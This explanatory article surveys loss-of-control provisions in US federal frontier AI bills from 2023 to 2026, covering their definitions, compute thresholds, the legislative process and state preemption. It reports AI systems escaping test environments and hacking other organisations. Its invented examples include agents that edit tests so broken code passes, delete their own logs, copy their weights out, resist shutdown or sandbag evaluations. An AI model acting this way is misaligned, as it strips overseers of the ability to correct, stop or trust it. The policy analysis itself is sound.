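# Loss-of-control provisions in proposed US federal frontier AI legislation, 2023 to 2026

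## Loss of control, frontier models and how Congress handles a bill

Between 2023 and 2026, members of the United States Congress made a series of proposals to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The first dealt mainly with licensing and with people who might use AI to make weapons. From 2025 on, a growing number also named loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside what its developers or operators intend or permit, in ways they cannot readily correct or stop. The proposed remedies ranged from federal testing to twenty-year prison terms. None of the proposals had become law by December 1, 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that, without a federal framework, AI remained subject to state laws and general-purpose statutes.

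### Loss of control, misuse and malfunction

Road-safety regulators use "loss of control" to mean roughly that steering no longer governs where a car goes, as when a car slides on ice towards a ditch even though the driver is steering correctly. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found this usage when they compared the term across industries for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The AI equivalent might be an agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision) that is told to tidy a company's files and keeps copying them to an outside server after its operator orders it to stop. Unlike ice, an AI system may also obstruct recovery by hiding what it is doing or disabling the tool that would halt it.

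Misuse differs from loss of control because the person still controls the system, as when a driver aims at a pedestrian or someone gets a chatbot to explain how to culture a pathogen. In an ordinary malfunction, the car fails to start or the chatbot invents a court case, and someone notices and corrects it or switches it off. Malfunction and loss of control are harder to tell apart than either is from misuse. Stix and colleagues name two possible triggers for loss of control: misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and "pure malfunction", where something simply breaks. Whatever the cause, the test is whether people can still correct or stop the system in time.

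The distinction matters to anyone drafting a law because misuse and loss of control call for different safeguards. A developer can fight misuse by vetting customers and training the model to refuse certain requests. Those measures do little against loss of control, which can happen without a malicious customer. The useful safeguards in that case are tests for concealed behaviour, monitoring while the system runs, and a working shutdown mechanism.

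Several incidents in 2026 made the idea concrete. OpenAI disclosed in July that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company. A configuration error had given Meta's model internet access, so human error and the model's unauthorised conduct both contributed.

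Whether such events count as loss of control depends on the definition, and Stix and colleagues found no agreed one. Some definitions count control as lost only when there is no clear path to regaining it, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require that. Stix and colleagues propose a scale with three degrees: deviation (some harm, fairly easy to contain), bounded loss of control (great damage, containable at a possibly great cost) and strict loss of control (permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction). The 2026 incidents probably belong at the bottom of that scale, since the companies could still intervene and nobody has described damage on a national scale. This makes it hard for legislators to decide which events companies must report. A duty to report every deviation may overwhelm the government with minor reports, while one limited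 to strict loss of control would produce its first report too late.

### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

Most of the proposals apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and not to ordinary software. Drafters have mostly defined these models by the amount of computation used to train them. Section 2 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps such as an addition or a multiplication). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. S. 2938, the 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses the same number. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains the high threshold as a way to cover frontier-class models and exclude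 routine commercial AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used this figure to decide which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A rule of thumb gives a sense of the size. Training a standard language model takes about

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text comes to 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^26. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, would need some 3,200 years for that. Twenty thousand of them running flat out would need about 58 days.

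Legislators care about what a model can do, and the amount of computation used to train it is only a proxy for that. Nobody can test a model's dangerous abilities before the model exists, but a developer can estimate the computation from the size of the planned training run, so legal duties can attach early. More computation has also generally produced more capable models. The main alternative is to define the covered systems by capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their 2026 bill, does this by defining superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition is closer to what legislators worry about, but somebody has to measure the capability, quite possibly after training has finished.

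Training compute also becomes a less accurate proxy over time. Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one, and a finished model often performs better if it computes for longer before it answers. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department official in charge to consider efficiency gains when reviewing the threshold every two years, but it only allows the official to raise the threshold. If a more efficient method produced dangerous abilities in a model trained with 10^25 operations, that would be a reason to lower the threshold, which would take another act of Congress.

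The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets its threshold in dollars, covering systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at prevailing cloud prices. If a chip-hour costs $2 and chips run at 40 percent of their peak rate, 10^26 operations cost roughly $140 million, so the dollar and operations thresholds are currently similar. They will diverge as computing gets cheaper, because $100 million will buy more operations without any change to the bill's text. The bill does, however, have the Department of Homeland Security revisit its definitions every year. Both bills also test company size, so crossing the computing threshold does not by itself trigger every duty.

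### From framework to statute

A framework sets out what a law should achieve and leaves the legal wording for later, though press coverage often uses "bill", "plan" and "framework" interchangeably. Senator Ted Cruz published a framework in 2025, which Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) described as the "broad strokes of a plan". He released it with a draft bill that covered only one part of it, a regulatory "sandbox" for AI companies.

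A discussion draft contains legal wording, but its sponsors have not filed it. The cover of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has blanks for the bill number, the committee and the statement of purpose. Sponsors circulate such drafts to collect objections while the text is still easy to change. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) makes this point to clients about another draft from the same month. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who sponsored the House draft, later filed one part of it as the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

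Introduction, the formal filing that gives a bill a number and a place in the record, is easy to confuse with the bill's announcement. MeriTalk dated the introduction of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act to September 3, 2026, but that day the sponsors were still calling the bill "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). They unveiled it on September 23, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

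After a bill is introduced, the chamber refers it to the committee responsible for its subject. Referral requires nothing from the sponsors and is little evidence that the bill will advance. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, September 29, 2025, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees at once, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in the House as H.R. 9917 on the same day, July 23, 2026.

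Most bills stop in committee. A committee that takes a bill seriously may hold hearings and then a markup, a session in which members propose and vote on changes to the text before deciding whether to send it to the full chamber. The chair largely controls which bills get a markup. In a floor vote, the House usually needs a simple majority to pass a bill. The Senate generally needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate, so a bill there can face several votes before the one on passage. On November 9, 2026, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits, but still had amendments to work through before a vote on passage, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Both chambers must pass identical text before it goes to the president, who signs or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Steptoe's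 *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills current in February 2026, listed one that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns sexual images published without consent. A few others had passed one chamber, and most had the status "Introduced".

Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end lapses. Sponsors can file the same text again in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts over at committee referral. S. 5616, which Senator Mitt Romney introduced in December 2024, lapsed about two weeks later. The bills of 2025 and 2026 belong to the 119th Congress, which ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress in the November 2026 elections. The weeks between those elections and January 3 form a "lame-duck" session, in which the outgoing members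 still vote.

A proposal can avoid much of this by being attached to another bill. Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, every year for more than six decades, and few members want to be the ones who stop it. It therefore attracts riders, which are provisions that might never get floor time of their own. Committee leaders negotiate the final text, and the president must accept or veto the whole bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of both parties were trying to attach limits on AI chip exports to the defence act for fiscal year 2027, with support from the leaders of both parties in the House.

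### Floors, ceilings and state law

States had their own AI laws by then. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires frontier developers to report certain incidents, including loss of control. Any federal act therefore raises the question of whether it would preempt, or displace, state law. Federal law can do this because the Constitution makes it supreme.

In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that it overrides state law. The clause can be broad, like the three-year override of state laws on AI development that CQ-Roll Call's Mollenkamp found in the Great American AI Act draft. It can also be very narrow, like the clause in the AI Kill Switch Act that would exempt nonpublic information companies submit under the act from state open-records laws. In conflict preemption, a court sets aside a state law without such a clause, either because nobody could obey both the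 state and federal laws or because the state law stands in the way of what Congress was trying to do.

A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states keep stricter rules, while a federal ceiling overrides them. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident. If a state required the report in three days, a floor would leave that deadline in force, and the company could satisfy both laws by filing within three days. A ceiling would void the state deadline. If Congress didn't address state laws, the company could still meet both deadlines by filing early, so to avoid the shorter one it would have to persuade a court that it obstructs the federal scheme. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors promised a "uniform national standard", which is the language of a ceiling (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). By late November,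 according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Trahan was reworking the bill to displace only weaker state laws, which would make it a floor.

### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 framework would require federal tests before a model's release and includes voluntary incident reporting, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). The framework contains a proposal called the SAFE AI Act. Three House members used the same name for their own outline in November.

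| Proposal | Sponsors | Form | Main mechanism | Names loss of control? | Last recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan framework, September 2023 | Blumenthal, Hawley | Framework | Licences from an independent oversight body | No | Release, September 2023 |
| Extreme-risk framework, April 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran, King | Framework | Federal oversight of frontier models | Focus on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats | Release, April 2024; basis for S. 5616 |
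| S. 5616, December 2024 | Romney and others | Introduced bill | Review office in the Commerce Department | Focus on the same threats | Lapsed January 2025 |
| S. 2938, September 29, 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Introduced bill | Testing programme in the Energy Department | Yes | Referral to Senate Commerce, September 29, 2025 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 4, 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan | Discussion draft | Frontier-model rules; three-year override of state laws on AI development | See the FRONTIER Act, which took over its frontier rules | Partial refiling as the FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
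| Warner framework, July 21, 2026 | Warner | Framework | Federal testing before release | Not in Crowell & Moring's summary | Release, July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 23, 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan | Introduced bill | Published safety plans, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Yes, as a reportable incident | Referral to two House committees, July 23; rewrite under way in November |
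| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), July 23, 2026 | Lieu, Moran | Introduced bill | Shutdown capability and federal shutdown orders | Yes, with a definition | Introduction, July 23, 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 23, 2026 | Sanders, Casar | Introduced bill | Ban, development pause and new federal department | In substance: systems that subvert shutdown commands | Introduction, September 2026 |
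| Cantwell framework, 2026 | Cantwell | Framework | Prompt reporting of safety and security incidents | Yes, for autonomous agents | In circulation by November 18, 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (House), November 2026 | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Outline | No bill text yet | No bill text yet | Release of outline, November 2026 |

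## How the bills define loss of control

S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, lists seven kinds of behaviour that count as loss of control, and a system can exhibit six of them without harming anyone. The FRONTIER Act makes loss of control a reportable incident but never defines the phrase. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade control, but only above a threshold of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. One bill can therefore cover an event that the other does not.

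### The seven limbs in S. 2938

Section 3(12) of S. 2938 defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of seven things. The table paraphrases the first six and quotes the last. The examples are invented.

| Limb | What the system does | Example | Harm needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Acts against its instructions or programming | A chatbot with orders to answer in English answers in French | No |
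| B | Breaks a rule that its designers or operators set | A shopping agent with a $100 limit spends $120 | No |
| C | Changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation | An agent adds a forbidden command to its own list of permitted ones | No |
| D | Operates beyond its intended scope | A customer-service bot starts giving tax advice | No |
| E | Pursues goals other than the intended ones | A coding agent edits the tests so that a broken program passes | No |
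| F | Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | An agent deletes the log of its own actions | No |
| G | "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity" | A system that runs a water supply fails in a way nobody foresaw and poisons a city | Yes |

Limbs A to F set no minimum amount of damage, and they apply whether or not anyone can correct the system. A company might argue that the word "otherwise" in limb G implies that the other six limbs also describe harmful behaviours, so a court should require harm for all of them. That reading would exclude the French-speaking chatbot, but it suits limb F poorly, because the reason to care about an agent that disables its off switch is the damage it could do later. Limb G is itself uncertain, because poisoning one city's water would harm a great many people but may not be "harmful to humanity".

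Taken literally, the list covers even a model that behaves well, because limb A refers to instructions from "designers or operators", and those two groups can disagree. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot never to write malware, and a business that licenses the chatbot orders it to write some. Refusing would go against the operator's instruction (limb A) and complying would break the designer's rule (limb B), so either response is a loss-of-control scenario. The bill could fix this by ranking the designer's rules above the operator's, but it does not.

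The definition has no minimum system size either, so it covers any AI system, even a spam filter. The bill uses the threshold of 10^26 operations only to identify the systems that the Energy Department would test. It lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of those systems, subject to approval by Congress, but gives no similar power over the seven limbs of the loss-of-control definition.

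### Scheming behavior, and attempts

Section 3(14) of S. 2938 separately defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, such as hiding its true capabilities and objectives or attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. This definition partly overlaps with limb F. An agent that openly ignores a stop command falls under limb F but is not scheming, because it has deceived nobody. An agent that reports that it has stopped and then carries on meets both definitions. A model that deliberately fails a test of its hacking skills, so that its developer thinks it harmless, is scheming even if it leaves every control in place.

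The phrase "behavior by an AI system to deceive" seems to cover only behavior whose purpose is to deceive. A chatbot that invents a court case misleads its operator, but there is usually no reason to think that misleading was the aim. Testers would have to infer the purpose from other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or whether the falsehoods stop when they no longer benefit the model. Purpose is probably the hardest part of the definition to apply, and the bill gives no guidance on it.

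Section 3(2) uses the term "adverse AI incident" to cover both loss-of-control scenarios and scheming behavior. The term also covers the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns a system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. The Energy Department's testing program would estimate how likely such incidents are for each advanced system.

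The last item on the list is an attempt to carry out any of the others, so an agent that tries to switch off its monitor and fails has still caused an adverse incident. This suits a testing programme, because most attempts should fail in a well-built test environment, and counting only successes would leave almost nothing to record. The drafting is a little careless, though, because the definition of scheming already includes "attempting" to subvert oversight, so the bill technically covers an attempt to attempt it. The bill also leaves open whether the attempt must be the system's own or can be a person's.

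### Catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act covers loss of control under two terms. The definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what developers must plan for and when the Commerce Department may issue an emergency order, and the definition of "critical safety incident" determines what developers must report.

Under section 2(6) of the FRONTIER Act, a model that evades the control of its developer or user presents a catastrophic risk only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion. The same thresholds apply to the two other behaviours the section lists. One is giving non-public help with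 chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. The other is acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Because the definition describes a risk, a model can meet it before it hurts anyone. If engineers learned that a model running several chemical plants ignored stop commands, they could foresee more than 50 casualties. An agent that escaped to a rented server and stayed idle would be much harder to classify. The bill doesn't specify how probable harm must be for a risk to be "material", so officials and developers could disagree in good faith about whether the idle agent meets the definition.

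The bill also does not define "incident", although the threshold must be met by a single one. If an agent escaped its operator's control and stole $20 million from each of 60 banks over a month, the $1.2 billion total would pass the threshold only if the thefts counted as one incident. Each theft alone would fall far below it.

### A reportable incident without a definition

Section 2(7) lists four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), or their modification or exfiltration; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; "loss of control of such model"; and certain kinds of deception. None of the 22 numbered definitions in Section 2 covers loss of control. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* repeats the phrase without explaining it. The AI Kill Switch Act does define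 loss of control.

A developer who looked elsewhere for a definition would find disagreement over whether control must also be hard to regain. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a real case in which a coding system wiped a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The event counts as loss of control under the European Union's code of practice, but not under the definition in the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, because control was easy to regain. Under the FRONTIER Act, one company could use the European definition and report such events while a competitor used the other definition and did not report them.

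The rest of the bill narrows the possible meanings somewhat. Harm from a catastrophic risk is already listed separately, so "loss of control" must cover something short of catastrophe, or it would add almost nothing. Section 9, which lists the subjects on which states could no longer impose new duties, refers to "loss of control over a deployed model". Section 2 omits the word "deployed", and incident reports must state whether the event involved internal use, so a model that escaped control inside the company before release probably counts. The bill is less clear about a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. The developer can no longer direct or shut down the copies, but it gave up that ability on purpose, and "loss" suggests an accident. The bill should settle this explicitly, since open release is common.

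It is unclear who would decide what counts as loss of control. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power of the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security as "narrow". The bill requires rules on safety plans, the licensing of auditors and what counts as a significant modification, but not on what counts as loss of control. It also allows rules on the format of reports and the additional information they must contain, and the Under Secretary might use that power to publish examples of loss of control. A court could disagree with those examples, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute after the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024. In practice, each developer would decide first, since its duty to report begins when it has reason to believe that an incident has occurred.

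The deception provision, by contrast, has too many conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, so a model that deceives a customer, an outside auditor or a government tester does not qualify. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. It must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", so the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion applies again.

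That last condition is difficult to apply to a single event. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that its model will contribute to a catastrophe, then raises the estimate to 1 in 1,000 after catching the model falsifying its activity logs. The estimated risk is ten times greater, but it has risen by only 0.09 percentage points. The tenfold increase could support an argument that the change is material, while a company that would rather not file could cite the 0.09-point rise to argue that it isn't.

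### The June draft and California's SB 53

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act changed these definitions between June and July 2026. The Great American AI Act draft defined a critical safety incident as unauthorised access to weights, "loss of control", or any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. Read literally, the last item would have covered every successful jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. By July the sponsors had removed that item, added the deception provision, required that catastrophic harm come from a single incident, and added cyber weapons to the list of weapons. They kept the term "loss of control" but still did not define it.

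Much of the new wording resembles that of California's Senate Bill 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, the day Hawley introduced S. 2938. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets the same thresholds for catastrophic risk (more than 50 people or more than $1 billion from a single incident) and lists evasion of control in almost the same words. Its deception provision has the same exception for evaluations and requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk.

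California's law limits its loss-of-control provision to "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", a phrase that a California State Assembly committee analysis repeats. The law also covers stolen model weights only if the theft results in death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has neither condition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the June draft with state laws, states that the draft, unlike those laws, does not require actual harm. This slightly overstates California's requirements, because the state's deception provision does not require injury. The comparison is right about loss of control, and the federal sponsors kept the broader wording when they rewrote the bill in July.

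SB 53 does not define loss of control either, but California's injury requirement makes this less of a problem, because a company can usually tell whether someone was injured, even though it may dispute whether it lost control. The requirement also leaves a gap in coverage. An agent's escape that caused $900 million in damage but injured nobody would probably not be a critical safety incident in California, since the damage is below $1 billion and the loss-of-control provision requires an injury. It would almost certainly be reportable under the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office names SB 53 among the state laws the bill is meant to override, so on this point a federal override would replace a narrower definition with a broader one.

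### Three cases

The scale that Stix and colleagues propose gives an outside check on where these definitions draw their lines. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control, S. 2938's among them. Twelve were concrete enough to price. They graded these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic cost as a stand-in for both:

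score = 100 × log10(cost in dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14).

Stix and colleagues end the lowest degree, deviation, at $1.4 billion, a score of about 62. They took the figure from a 2011 federal risk assessment and adjusted it for inflation. The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold for catastrophe scores about 61, which is almost exactly where they think an event becomes a national concern. The least costly of their twelve scenarios cost $30 billion, a score of about 71. Most of what limbs A to F of S. 2938 cover falls far below that.

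| Case | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 | Stix and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes files that its user told it to leave alone | Loss-of-control scenario (limbs A and B) | Unclear; probably no incident if the user can stop the agent and restore the files | No incident without death or injury | Deviation |
| A model deceives its developer during a test built to provoke deception | Scheming behavior, so an adverse AI incident | No incident, because of the exception for evaluations | No incident, for the same reason | No harm to grade |
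| An agent copies itself to an outside server and resists shutdown but harms no one | Loss-of-control scenario (limb F, probably D); scheming too if it hid what it was doing | Critical safety incident, as loss of control and perhaps also as exfiltration of weights | No incident, unless it deceived the developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | No cost, but possibly high persistence |

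The FRONTIER Act also leaves unclear whose control matters in the case of the deleted files. The user lost control for a moment, while the developer may never hear about it and can still withdraw the model at any time. The catastrophic-risk definition refers to the control of "such developer or a user", but the incident definition does not specify whose control must be lost. The act does not apply if the agent uses a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

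The exception for deception tests is sensible because developers deliberately build situations in which lying to a monitor would help a model reach its goal. Without the exception, a company that tested more thoroughly for deception would have to file more reports. The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, so a developer could not rely on it if a model tampered with its monitoring during an ordinary test of programming skill. S. 2938 needs no such exception because the government itself would run the tests and would want to know about any deception they revealed.

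The FRONTIER Act and California's law differ most on the self-copying agent. Even if its developer denied having lost control, an agent that copied its own weights to an outside server would arguably have exfiltrated them without authorisation, and nothing in the FRONTIER Act requires a human to have done it. That reading would not cover an agent that copied only its instructions and kept calling the original model over the internet. The case also shows a weakness in Stix and colleagues' scale. They describe persistence partly as the difficulty of stopping a system from taking further unintended actions, which could be extreme here, but they assign each scenario the same dollar figure for persistence as for severity. An escape that has cost nothing so far therefore gets no score for either. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect proxy, but it seems unsuitable for near misses.

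The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 was a more harmful version of this case, since the models compromised another company's systems. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) connected the escape to the FRONTIER Act and criticized most people for treating it as a mistake to learn from that required no new rules. Under the act, the escape would very likely be reportable as loss of control. Its origin in a test would not exempt it, because the exception for evaluations applies only to deception. California's loss-of-control provision would not cover the escape unless somebody was hurt.

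### Ordinary bugs

Critics can object that a definition like the one in S. 2938 covers ordinary software faults. Nearly every bug makes a program act contrary to someone's instructions, and language models often depart from instructions. Under such a definition, a chatbot that handles 100 million requests a day and ignores a minor instruction in one of every thousand would produce 100,000 loss-of-control scenarios daily. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions encourage "crying wolf", and that people will come to see loss of control as a remote and speculative threat if they keep seeing the label applied to trivial incidents.

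Supporters can reasonably defend the broad definition in S. 2938 as long as it is used only for testing. The bill does not require companies to report loss-of-control scenarios as they happen. It sets out what the Energy Department should test for, and tests that counted only serious harm would miss the tendency that leads to it. A system that ignores an instruction may do no harm in a spreadsheet but be dangerous in the control room of a power grid. Stix and colleagues similarly argue that policymakers should concentrate on where a system operates, what tools it can use and what permissions it has.

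This answer depends on how the department presents its results. The bill calls for data on the "likelihood" of adverse incidents. If a model ignores a trivial instruction once in a thousand tasks, the chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 tasks is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995 percent. Nearly every model would get the same alarming and useless figure. A separate rate for each limb would be far more informative, because it would distinguish a model that sometimes answers in the wrong language from one that sometimes disables its monitor. The bill permits separate rates but does not require them. The critics would be right if Congress copied the seven limbs into a reporting law without adding a measure of severity.

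### Early warnings

The objection to high harm thresholds is that they exclude the incidents regulators could learn from with the least harm. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #63* that governments need to hear about critical safety incidents so that they can intervene before those incidents escalate into catastrophes. The definition in California's SB 53 only partly serves that purpose, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An agent that copied itself to an outside server and took no further action would give regulators a useful warning, but SB 53 usually wouldn't cover it.

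Defenders of the thresholds can argue that they keep minor reports from overwhelming the office that reads them. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office described the FRONTIER Act as focusing on the largest developers, the most advanced models and "serious safety incidents". Governments can also learn about events that cause no harm in other ways. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and their published safety plans must cover the danger that a model circumvents oversight.

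Both routes depend on the developer's assessment of what might become catastrophic, which weakens them. A harmless escape is evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, but the developer interprets that evidence and has the most to lose from a bad finding. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by using "loss of control" without qualification, which makes the escape itself reportable. This is an advantage over California's wording, though the phrase needs a definition.

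A narrower remedy is to name the worrying behaviour and drop the harm requirement only for that. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, would require reports when a model attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. The Commerce Department would choose which models are covered based on their capabilities. This would cover the self-copying agent and leave out the deleted files, which seems about right. The bill may still need an exception for evaluations like the FRONTIER Act's, because developers who test for resistance to shutdown try to provoke it. No such exception appears in the announcement.

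## The Senate frameworks of 2023 and 2024

The first Senate proposals did not define loss of control. They would have required developers to get a federal body's permission before releasing a powerful model, and one version would also have required them to notify that body before training began. Requiring permission in advance makes sense for a danger like loss of control, because fining a company after its system has escaped does little good. But it works only if the examiners know what to test for, and a check at release comes too late to prevent problems during training or inside the company.

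Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licences for AI developers in September 2023. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a narrower licence in April 2024 and turned their proposal into a bill, S. 5616, that December. Witnesses had warned the Senate about uncontrollable systems before the first proposal, but none of the three texts mentions such systems.

### The July 2023 hearing

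On July 25, 2023, three AI experts testified before the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which Blumenthal chaired. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he began with the public's fear of a machine "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating". He wanted an agency that would write rules and fund research into countermeasures against dangers such as a system that resists being turned off. Hawley, the senior Republican, instead prioritized workers, children, consumers and national security, and called control of AI by a few corporations "the true nightmare".

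Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most specific proposals about control. He studies how people can keep power over systems more capable than themselves. The usual difficulty is that designers specify a system's objective badly, but with large language models, he said, nobody even knows what the objectives are. He asked for a mandatory kill switch that would operate if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. He also wanted the government to force rule-breaking systems off the market until the company could show that the violation would not recur. Russell put investment in human-level AI at roughly $10 billion a month, which no agency could match, and he expected the threat of a recall to make companies spend some of that money on understanding their own systems.

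Yoshua Bengio listed loss of control of superhuman AI among future risks and called for licences, independent audits and limits on systems with unacceptable risks. He told Blumenthal that the right regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100. He did not explain the figure in his answer, so it is best read as a statement of confidence. He also expected some danger to remain, especially from people who ignore the rules, so he wanted publicly funded research on defences.

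Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, grouped AI risks by when he expected them to arise. He spent most of his opening statement on biology, where he thought that within two or three years AI might supply the missing steps in making a weapon. He expected truly autonomous models later, though perhaps not much later. He recommended mandatory safety tests before release and argued that testing could start with one danger and later expand to many others.

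Blumenthal then asked whether the law should require developers to be able to terminate an AI system, an ability he noted Microsoft called "safety brakes". Amodei agreed. He said the science of testing was immature, so examiners would sometimes clear a model that turned out to be dangerous, and somebody would need a way to recall or modify it.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The text from Senator Blumenthal's office is a short list of principles under five headings, the most important of which is a licensing regime. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition.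 To qualify for a licence, a developer would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general.

This wording ties the licence to a company's programmes rather than to a particular model. A company could presumably release several models under one licence, because the framework does not require the licensing body to approve each release. The framework also sets no computing threshold, so somebody would have had to decide how far below GPT-4 a model could fall and still count as sophisticated.

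The framework's second main tool is liability. The oversight body could act against a company whose AI system breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that courts recognise, and victims could sue on their own. Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, would not cover AI. Blumenthal had defended private lawsuits at the July hearing, saying that agencies often become captives of the industries they regulate. A company could be liable if its agent escaped and damaged someone's property, even if nobody intended it. But liability would not apply to an escape that had not yet hurt anybody, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe if the damages exceed its assets.

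The framework puts "safety brakes" under consumer protection. Companies that use AI in high-risk or consequential situations would have to implement them, "including" giving notice when AI makes a decision and letting people ask for human review. For example, a bank customer could find out that software had refused her loan and have an employee review the decision. In July, "safety brakes" had meant a way to terminate a system. The framework never mentions a shutdown, although the word "including" means the requirement could still cover one.

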